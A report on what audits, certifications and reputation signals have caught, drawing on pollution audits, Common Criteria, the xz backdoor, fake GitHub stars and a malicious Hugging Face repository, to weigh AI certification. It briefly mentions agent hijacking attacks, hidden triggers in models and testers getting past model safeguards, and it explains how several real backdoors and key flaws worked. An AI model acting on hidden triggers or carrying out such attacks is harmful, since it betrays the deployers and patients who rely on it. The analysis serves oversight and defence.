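| Over the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Violations the auditor missed | about 65% | about 14% |

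The last line is a rough calculation from the other two, and it would be too low if auditors also reported violations that did not exist. By this estimate, the auditors whom the factories paid passed about two thirds of the violations. They often falsified readings to fall just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

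Price is part of the explanation. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (nearly $500 at the time), but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently never took the samples. The central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come from using different auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, presumably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for the worst violations.

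Duflo and colleagues tested the changes together, so they can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests the payment helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

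The experiment is relevant to the FRONTIER Act, under which AI developers would choose and pay their independent verification organisations. The Act relies partly on the threat that these organisations could lose their licences, and Gujarat's auditors already faced that threat. AI assessors might behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, because there would be few of them and a scandal would damage a well-known name. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors more reason to protect their reputation, but add that recent American experience shows this is not enough without oversight.

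### Grades in restaurant windows

Certificates can also work by informing customers, who then avoid bad products. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption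 debates that later researchers identified.

Daniel Ho's team wanted to test restaurant hygiene grades in Seattle and looked for lessons in the Los Angeles data. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added records of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The team found that an enormous salmonella outbreak, which investigators traced mostly to one egg ranch, had hit Southern California before the grades began. Illness peaked around 1994 and then fell across the region as egg producers cleaned up.

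Orange County, which borders Los Angeles, had not graded restaurants in modern times. Its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced the cards, while the Los Angeles rate fell by 20%. When Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical method to Southern California without Los Angeles, it produced an "effect" of grading about as large as the original estimate for Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. When they used those counties as the comparison and corrected a flaw in the method, the estimated effect of the Los Angeles cards disappeared.

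In their reply, Jin and Leslie agreed that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but maintained that it was large compared with the rest of the state. They suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, argue more convincingly that this is implausible, because the fall began years before the cards and extended over 55,000 square miles.

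Jin and Leslie had also used the fall in illness to show that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. Without that evidence, some of the rise in scores may be due to leniency, and Ho had already concluded in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable. Customers evidently did respond to the grades, so a grade can shift a lot of spending even if it measures the wrong thing.

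### A product that changes every few months

Patients take a new cancer drug for about two years before the FDA acts on a new danger, but AI developers often replace their models within months, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two fail in similar ways. But experience with AI models accumulates much faster than experience with drugs. For example, Airbnb's assistant handles more exchanges in an hour than most approval trials have patients.

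Repeat checks like those in Gujarat depend on an agreed measurement. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit on those numbers. No such limit exists for how much help a model may give a hacker. A second tester could still rerun an assessor's questions on the same version of the model and compare the scores. That would catch an assessor who never ran the tests, but not one who honestly ran useless tests, as a certifier of Epic's sepsis alarm might have done by relying on billing codes.

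The diesel case applies more easily to AI models, because the researchers only had to test the cars outside the laboratory. A hospital can do a similar test by running GLM-5.2 on its own notes, but the developer of a closed model decides what outsiders can test.

As with restaurants, it would be hard to tell whether AI certification had worked. If the FRONTIER Act passed and AI incidents then fell, the cause might be safeguards that would have improved without it. AISI's testers needed about 40 times as long to get past the safeguards of one leading model as those of another released six months earlier, with no certificate involved. To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need a comparison group of similar developers outside the scheme and several years of incident records from before it began.

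## What does the record of cybersecurity certification show?

Cybersecurity certification is a closer guide to AI misuse than the certification of medicines or cars, because hackers can read a security standard and attack whatever it leaves out. Certifiers have missed serious flaws in security products for years at a time, and outside researchers found the best-known ones. The most encouraging evidence comes from a British scheme that requires only basic precautions.

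### What the four schemes certify

A certificate under Common Criteria, an international standard, means that a laboratory has checked a product, such as a smart card chip, against a list of security claims. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm reviews how a company protects the data it handles. FedRAMP is the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, certifies that an organisation has firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection and a routine for security updates.

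*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that under Common Criteria, the vendor writes the document that sets the scope of the evaluation. The laboratory then checks the product against that document and runs its own tests. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the whole scheme, reports that this takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Products receive a grade from 1 to 7 for how thorough the evaluation was.

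A thorough evaluation can still have a narrow scope. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluators accepted the assumption that attackers could never connect anything to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, where most buyers would expect an attack. An AI developer that set the scope of its own evaluation could leave out agent hijacking in the same way.

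### The weak keys in Infineon's chips

In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations discovered that security chips from the German company Infineon were producing weak encryption keys. The chips were used in identity cards, laptops and login devices. The flaw became known as ROCA. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) trace it back to at least 2012 in certified devices, so it went undetected for about five years.

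The keys belonged to a method called RSA. Each user has a public number N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can impersonate the user. This is normally impossible because the primes are large and random. Infineon's software, probably to save time, built each prime from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of at least the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on), "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M, and only k and a are random. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 binary digits long, but k and a together have only 99 digits, so the software chose from about 2^99 possible primes instead of nearly 2^256. Nemec and colleagues showed that an attacker with only the public key could break a 1,024-bit key with at most $76 of rented computing, and a 2,048-bit key, the most common length, for about $40,000.

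*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, estimates that the flawed software was in at least tens of millions of devices. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55% had identity cards with weak keys.

The researchers found the flaw without seeing Infineon's code. They had the cards generate many keys and noticed that when the primes were divided by small numbers, some remainders came up more often than others. The certifiers did not have the source code either, because Infineon gave them the software only in compiled form. Nemec and colleagues add that Common Criteria rewards such secrecy by giving a product credit if its design would be hard for attackers to obtain. As with Volkswagen's cheating, outsiders discovered the problem by running a test that the certifiers had not run.

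Estonia's government could have run that test too, but its cards worked and it had no reason to suspect them. After the discovery, the researchers released free tools that let anyone test their own keys, because the formula leaves a pattern in the public key that a computer can recognise in microseconds.

Finding out which products shared the flaw was harder. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16, usually because one product contained another. Infineon had known about the flaw since February 2017, and in June a warning from an Austrian health service provider went to all EU countries. But it named a company that built cards around Infineon's chip, rather than Infineon itself, and Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same software. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September,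 shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

Deployers of AI models could face the same problem. If someone reported a hidden trigger in GLM-5.2, a hospital using a supplier's medical version under another name might not realise that the warning applied to its model.

Ansper (2017), in a presentation on the flaw for an Estonian audience, asked how it could have slipped through certification. He answered that a certificate doesn't show that a product is secure against all known and unknown threats.

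### Eighty evaluations and one missed flaw

Infineon's chips had a second, longer-lasting flaw. One step in creating a digital signature took slightly more or less time depending on a secret number. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that an attacker who held a YubiKey, a popular login device, for a few minutes could measure the difference with about €10,000 of equipment and later copy the device's secret key. Between 2010 and 2024, certified laboratories evaluated chips with this flaw about 80 times at the two highest levels of attack testing.

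If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it was about 0.02% (0.9^80). So either the chance was far below 10% each time, or the evaluations were not independent because evaluators kept looking in the same places. Both are plausible. Roche's firm, which specialises in this kind of attack, needed two years, and a laboratory that certifies a new version of a chip has little reason to start again.

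Roche also points out that people are safer with a flawed YubiKey than without one, because it still protects them from fake login pages, and an attacker has to get hold of the key to exploit the flaw. Certification did help with the repair. Infineon fixed its software, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency had to be certified again with the update.

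### Known flaws in certified products

Two flaws from one manufacturer are weak evidence about certified products in general. Janovsky and colleagues compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still in force, with the US government's database of known software flaws. They found at least one listed flaw in 362 of the certified products, about 7%.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The researchers could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, partly because smart card makers rarely report flaws there. More than half of those 684 had a known flaw, but that figure overstates the problem, since products often enter the database because someone found a flaw in them.

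About 59% of the flaws became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public, but vendors may have fixed them before the evaluation, and the certification documents rarely record whether they did.

Higher-graded products had almost as many flaws as lower-graded ones. The correlation was −0.02, on a scale where −1 would mean a higher grade always went with fewer flaws. But the flaws in higher-graded products were less severe, with a correlation of −0.28. This may mean that thorough evaluation catches the worst mistakes, or that vendors willing to pay for a high grade are more careful anyway. Janovsky and colleagues had no matching group of uncertified products, so they can't show whether certified products are safer. They could compare only the types of mistake, which were much the same as in open-source software.

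Certificates also seldom changed when someone found a flaw in a certified product. The researchers read 25 updates to certificates of products with known flaws. One update fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified, three years earlier. Several others dismissed a flaw as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons only in a confidential document. Of 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known flaw, so vendors and certifiers apparently seldom end a certificate early because of a flaw.

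Common Criteria must keep some good products off the market, but nobody has counted them. Small vendors may not be able to afford the evaluation. Roche notes that certification delays leave manufacturers selling hardware that looks outdated. A certificate also covers one fixed configuration, so a customer who installs a security fix may end up with an uncertified product. A hospital that accepted only certified versions of an AI model would likewise have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one whenever the developer fixed a safeguard.

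### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay a private certifier for a privacy seal to display to visitors. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, tested whether sites with a seal were safer. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on the websites of Microsoft and eBay.

Edelman judged the sites themselves using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that examined websites automatically. Its software gave each online form a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived, and it installed each download on a test machine to look for spyware. The data covered more than 500,000 leading sites. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when he compared only complex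 commercial sites.

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

P(seal | good site) > P(seal | bad site)

Edelman's figures imply that bad sites were about 2.2 times as likely as good ones to have the seal. A shopper who knew this would have treated the seal as a mild warning.

TRUSTe's seal was easy for websites to get, and they rarely lost it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), an earlier version of the study, notes that TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. Its income came from the sites it certified. Dishonest sites also had more to gain from the seal than famous shops that customers already trusted. The seal probably survived because TRUSTe's first members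 were reputable and visitors were slow to notice that later ones weren't.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one first had to change its website, policies or practices. That may well be true, but rejecting 12% isn't enough if the applicants are much worse than average. TRUSTe's better defence was that it certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor mostly measured junk mail and harmful downloads. Edelman accepts that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify, but argues that visitors took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

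A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter rules, and the sites that held it were slightly safer than other sites. So a voluntary AI seal would not necessarily attract the worst developers, but one that was easy to get might. Anthropic's draft bill would allow evaluators to certify themselves, and they could end up offering a seal that is too easy to get.

### Doubts about SOC 2 and FedRAMP

More recent disputes are about whether anyone did the checking and what happens when reviewers are not satisfied. Delve, an American start-up, sold software that used AI agents to collect evidence and write reports for SOC 2 and similar standards in days instead of weeks or months. In January 2026 it told Inc. magazine that it had more than 1,000 customers.

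That spring, a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve of fabricating audit reports. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the group claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, except for the company's name and logo. The group also said that draft reports contained conclusions before any auditor had done the work. These are allegations based on a leaked spreadsheet. A template can explain some repetition, but not conclusions written in advance.

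A bank that asks a supplier for a SOC 2 report usually sees only that one, and a copied report looks normal on its own. The former customers became suspicious by comparing notes, which deployers can do but a single auditor's client can't. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable for the consequences.

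The FedRAMP dispute concerns GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. In late 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers wrote that Microsoft had not supplied proper, detailed security documentation and that they could not confidently assess the system's security. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in 2026 that FedRAMP authorised the service anyway. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica's description of the notice that came with the approval as a kind of "buyer beware".

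Missing documents don't prove that GCC High was unsafe, but the reviewers had noticed the gap. The approval left out most of what they knew, so an agency that checked only whether a service was on the approved list would have missed the warning. ProPublica also found that cloud companies hire and pay the outside firms that help vet their services. The same arrangement worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

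### Does Cyber Essentials work?

Britain launched the Cyber Essentials certification scheme in 2014. The basic certificate relies on an organisation's answers about its own systems, and a higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds an independent technical audit. The National Cyber Security Centre says organisations with the certificate are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance than those without it. In 2024 the cybersecurity minister said the UK government could now "prove" the scheme made companies more secure.

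The figure doesn't prove that. It comes from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate, and a firm that received its policy free may forget to claim on it. A larger problem is that certified firms chose to apply, and they were probably among the most careful. *Trickle-down cyber economics*, a report by the news site The Record, points out that only about 31,000 of Britain's more than 5 million eligible organisations, or 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024.

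Invented numbers can show how much this could distort the result. Suppose the certificate does nothing, but only careful firms apply for it. Each year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim, and four in five uncertified firms are careless. Then 8.2% of uncertified firms make a claim, compared with 1% of certified ones, so certified firms make claims 88% less often. This example needs a tenfold gap in claim rates between careful and careless firms, so careful applicants probably don't explain the entire 92%, but they could explain a lot of it.

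Laboratory tests avoid this problem because they compare the same weaknesses with and without the protections. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of this kind, run at Lancaster University with government funding. An impact evaluation that the UK government published in 2024 cites the finding that the protections dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could reach over the internet. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article on the same work, limits the claim to remote attacks with widely available tools, the type the scheme was designed to stop.

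The tests show that the protections work when an organisation applies them properly. They don't show how many certified organisations do so. *Mind the security gap* notes that several well-known British victims of attacks held the certificate at the time. For comparison, the impact evaluation also surveyed 516 organisations that had never been certified, but survey answers depend on what organisations notice and are willing to report.

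The best evidence from real use may be a case the NCSC describes, in which a company required about 2,800 partner firms to get certified and then saw around 80% fewer security incidents among them. Because the firms did not choose certification themselves, this avoids much of the bias that arises when more careful firms are the ones that apply. However, a company is most likely to impose such a rule after a bad year, and incidents might then have fallen anyway.

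In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 actual breaches to see where each protection could have stopped the attacker. The protections were most useful at the start of an attack. Once an attacker was inside, organisations also needed measures that the scheme leaves out, such as backups and monitoring.

The reason certified firms do better matters less to a buyer than to a government. A bank choosing between two suppliers benefits from knowing which one is careful, even if the certificate did nothing to make it so. But if the government forced every supplier to get certified, careless ones would have the certificate too, and the certificate would be worth only as much as the protections it requires. The same would happen to an AI certificate that began as a voluntary scheme for cautious developers and later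 became mandatory.

### HAWK and an attack found with AI

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed so that even a future quantum computer couldn't forge the signatures. Its design team included researchers from Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had reached the third round of a public contest in which experts try to break each other's proposals.

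On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours for about $100,000. Paganini's *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (2026) notes that experts had missed it in two years of review. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their proposal the next day.

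The attack roughly halves the size of the hardest step in recovering the secret key. The work grows exponentially with that size, so a key that should have taken 2^128 operations to break would take about 2^64, or about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Reviewers missed the flaw in HAWK for two years, but the review process kept HAWK out of use while someone else found it. HAWK therefore had no users to protect, whereas the ROCA flaw was already in tens of millions of devices when researchers discovered it. Many of those devices could not be repaired because the software was in permanent memory. Delaying HAWK also did little harm, since NIST had already approved other signature methods that resist quantum computers.

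NIST's contest had another advantage over Common Criteria. Its entrants publish their designs, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission to attack HAWK. But it was partly luck that Anthropic found the attack first. A criminal or spy agency with a similar model would have had good reason to keep the attack secret until HAWK was in use.

AI models get no comparable waiting period, and the FRONTIER Act would not create one. A delay would also be a bigger drawback than it was for HAWK, because users often want the newest model for abilities that older ones lack.

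Certifiers can use the same tools as attackers. The search that broke HAWK cost $100,000, less than many Common Criteria evaluations, so a laboratory could add a similar search to each evaluation and repeat it when a stronger model appeared. A 25-bed hospital couldn't afford that for every product it buys. If certifiers don't do this, certificates will lose value faster than before, because a review that satisfied experts in 2024 is weak evidence that a model couldn't find a flaw in 2026.

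### The case for a minimum standard

Supporters of Cyber Essentials don't claim that it stops every attack. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* compares most attacks to a thief trying the front door to see if it is unlocked, and calls the scheme the minimum that every organisation should have.

The Lancaster tests support this argument as long as most attackers use simple tools. The record number of attacks in Britain is weak evidence against it, since fewer than 1% of organisations were certified. But a minimum standard can do harm if people treat it as enough. A buyer might stop asking a supplier questions once it has seen the certificate. Easy attacks may also become more sophisticated as AI models give ordinary criminals better tools.

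The value of a minimum standard for AI depends largely on what it requires. If a certificate required only resistance to the 31 known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2, developers could train their models against those attacks and leave them open to others. A fixed list of tests therefore loses value once it is public. Precautions stay useful longer because they don't depend on predicting the attack. A hospital that gives its letter-writing model access to one patient's file at a time limits the damage even from hijacking methods that nobody has thought of yet.

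## How well does reputation catch dangerous open-source software and models?

Most companies already run software that no certifier has checked. Anyone can read, change and reuse open-source code. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 97% of applications contain some. Developers choose open-source code mostly by reputation, and people choose open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 in much the same way.

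### How developers decide what to trust

Someone choosing an open-source package can read its code, or trust that others have read it. They can look up its maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in, and read the problems users have reported. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, shows how many users have starred a project. Package registries such as npm, which distributes JavaScript code, count downloads. A free tool called Scorecard rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10, for example by checking whether a second person reviews each change.

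Most of these signals are poor indicators of danger. A user can star a project without ever running it, and a maintainer who answers every question politely may still write insecure code. In theory, enough people look at a project that somebody will notice a problem.

The programmer Eric Raymond summed up this theory in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon notice almost any problem and someone will see how to fix it. That is plausible for bugs that annoy people, such as one that crashes a program. But users may not notice a security flaw, because the program still works normally for them.

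### Two years of Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw of this kind in OpenSSL, open-source software that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending the server a short message, which the server sent back. The request stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and get back the letter plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

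OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014. Anyone could have read the code in those two years, but only a handful of people worked on it regularly. Then Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently within weeks of each other, so it was not especially hard for experts to find once they looked. Certification didn't catch the flaw either, because the US government certificate covered only OpenSSL's encryption module and the flaw was in another part of the software.

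Zahan and colleagues cite research by Meneely and others showing that projects with more developers have more vulnerabilities. This doesn't necessarily refute Raymond's claim that more eyes make bugs easier to find, because bigger projects also have more code to get wrong, and extra reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unreported. Counts of reported flaws can't separate these effects.

### The xz backdoor

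Heartbleed was an accident, but an attacker worked patiently for two years to compromise xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows how the attacker earned the project's trust.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a harmless improvement in October 2021, and then many more. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran xz as an unpaid hobby and had told users that long-term mental health problems limited his work. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained about the slow progress and urged him to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release and arranged to receive the reports on xz from Google's automated bug-finding service.

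In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Most of it was inside files that looked like compressed test data. The script that switched it on was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so reviewers who read only the source would have seen almost nothing.

Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Linux were using too much computing power. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz and raised the alarm 33 days after the first bad release, while it was still mostly in test versions of Linux. He said he was not a security researcher.

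Freund, a user watching his own machine, caught an attack that a reviewer of the source code would probably have missed, which counts in favour of deployers' own judgment. But Jia Tan's reputation had made the attack possible and nearly kept it hidden, because developers had little reason to doubt a maintainer with a two-year record. Red Hat's Linux versions had begun showing memory errors in xz on 4 March, more than three weeks before Freund's warning. Jia Tan published a fix unrelated to the real cause, then quietly repaired the backdoor a day later.

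Luck also played a part, since Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had been faster. Nobody seems to have asked who Jia Tan was. A certifier could have, but only if it had chosen to examine a hobby project.

### Stars for sale

Jia Tan's record took more than two years to build, but anyone can buy GitHub stars in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then went quiet, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that kept starring the same projects at about the same time.

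They found about six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had apparently run campaigns to collect them. In July 2024, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had run such a campaign. Some of these projects may be innocent, but 90% of the 18,617 had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Their names suggest that most offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots as bait for malware.

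Few of these projects reached professional developers. Only 78 appeared on GitHub's Trending page, and 229 had published packages, most of them unused by other open-source packages. The security company Socket, which worked with the researchers, found packages with fake stars in 283 of about two million lists of its customers' software components.

Fake stars also brought little real attention. A 1% increase in a project's real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.07% for a 1% increase in fake stars. After two months, fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. He and colleagues still advise against relying on stars alone for important decisions, and fake stars apparently helped lure people looking for free copies of Photoshop.

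### Do security scores predict flaws?

Scorecard ratings depend on how a project is run, so they are harder to buy than stars. Zahan and colleagues compared the ratings of 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the registry for Python code, with the number of vulnerabilities reported in each. Each extra point went with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, though they had expected packages with better scores to have fewer. The individual practices explained at most 12% of the differences between packages.

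Good practices probably don't cause flaws. Popular projects may have both better practices and more people looking for vulnerabilities. The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it couldn't show whether good practices prevent a first one.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried again with 146,951 npm packages, including many with no known flaws. They counted unfixed vulnerabilities in each project and its dependencies, and adjusted for the project's age, size and popularity. This time higher scores went with fewer vulnerabilities. After matching similar projects, they estimated that an above-median score meant about 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities, compared with an average of 16.4 per project.

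That is a modest benefit, and some of it may come from the measure itself, because Scorecard's overall rating normally includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities. In the matched comparison, better-scoring projects also appeared to take about 75 days longer to replace a vulnerable component, when the average across all projects was nearly three years. The slower repairs were mainly in small, old projects. Large, new projects with good scores were faster than similar projects with poor scores.

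A bank could reasonably use Scorecard to decide which packages to examine first, but neither study tested whether it would reveal sabotage. One of its checks rewards regular maintainer activity, and Jia Tan was very active.

### Malicious packages caught within hours

Attackers can also skip the years of work and steal a trusted maintainer's account. On 31 March 2026, someone did this to the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week. The attacker published two versions that installed software for controlling victims' computers remotely. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), a security researcher at Datadog, found that the attack lasted about three hours, until npm removed both versions.

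According to CSO Online (2026), several security companies that monitor npm flagged the packages within minutes. The attacker's only change was to add a new component that carried the malware, the sort of change an automated comparison can spot. Ordinary users noticed too, but a project's own reporting channels are of little use when the attacker controls them. VPN Central's *Axios npm compromise pushed cross-platform malware through poisoned releases* reports that the attacker deleted users' warnings from the project's page, so people had to contact npm directly. Jia Tan had similarly controlled where some of the bug reports on xz went.

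Three hours was still long enough to do damage. Axios gets 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million every three hours, though only people and machines requesting the newest version got the malware. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports several cases among the security company's own customers, mostly on developers' computers.

A similar attack in September 2025 altered 18 npm packages, including the widely used chalk and debug, after a maintainer fell for a fake email. The security company Aikido spotted the attack, and the altered versions were available for about two hours.

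These alarms came from specialists who watch a whole registry on behalf of many customers. They don't certify anything, and no single hospital could afford to do this work itself. But a hospital can benefit from their work by waiting. One that never installed a version less than a week old would have avoided both attacks. It would also have had to wait a week for urgent security fixes unless it made exceptions, and the rule would not have protected it from xz or Heartbleed.

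### The fake OpenAI model

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face, imitating a model that OpenAI had released. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's description copied OpenAI's almost word for word, except that it told users to run a script. On Windows, the script appeared to load a model while secretly downloading a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

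The repository rose to first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Almost all the likes were fake. HiddenLayer, a security company, found that 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. It believes somebody inflated the downloads too, which is likely, but it published no comparable evidence. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that automated systems and repeated downloads can inflate Hugging Face's counts. So nobody outside Hugging Face can say how many people downloaded the repository or how many ran the script.

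Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, some with names resembling those of well-known models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The attacker had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer identified the fake OpenAI model. The fake model's place on the trending list probably brought it more victims, but may also have drawn the attention that led to its removal.

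Hugging Face itself checks uploads with several automatic scanners. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested these scanners in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They uploaded four harmless model files and seven that would run an attacker's code. Hugging Face labelled four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished checking the last. It also labelled two of the harmless files "Unsafe". The researchers picked files that would be hard for scanners, so these aren't typical error rates. But the two malicious files labelled "Safe" were in a format that none of the scanners could check, so "not checked" would have been more accurate.

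People rely on these checks. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who work with models said they would be more comfortable loading one from a hub with scanners. The survey was small and its participants were volunteers.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) mentions an earlier search that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. That is a small number for a site with millions of models, but the search may have missed some, because attackers know how to hide from scanners, for instance by delaying the harmful step. The Safetensors file format cannot contain runnable code, which removes this danger from the weights file. It does not protect against a separate script like the one in the fake OpenAI repository, or against harmful behaviour in the weights themselves.

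### How engineers choose models

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports interviews with 12 engineers who build on other people's models. Almost all considered popularity important, and one said that lots of downloads made a model a good place to start. The engineers typically picked a few candidates, adapted them to their own task and compared the results.

That is a reasonable way to find a model that fits. Nine of the 12 said that a model's performance often differed from what its developer had claimed, so their own testing caught some of these discrepancies. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks. At the time, only 199 of the 6,243 organisations on Hugging Face, about 3%, had verified their identity, so engineers who trusted well-known names often had no proof of who had uploaded a model.

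Most models have hardly any reputation to judge them by. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with all 2.7 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026 and removed the newest and the smallest. Of the 967,002 left, only 66,909 (7%) had at least two likes. Even among these, likes and downloads were only moderately correlated (0.36).

The popular models had longer descriptions and more code examples. These help users but are easy to fake. The Open-OSS repository, for example, copied OpenAI's description. Popular models also tend to become more popular, because users can sort models by downloads or likes and will see the leaders first.

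A hospital that accepted only popular models would reject many good ones, though nobody has counted how many. For example, a model that a university trained on Spanish medical notes might be what the hospital needs but have only three likes.

### Reading weights

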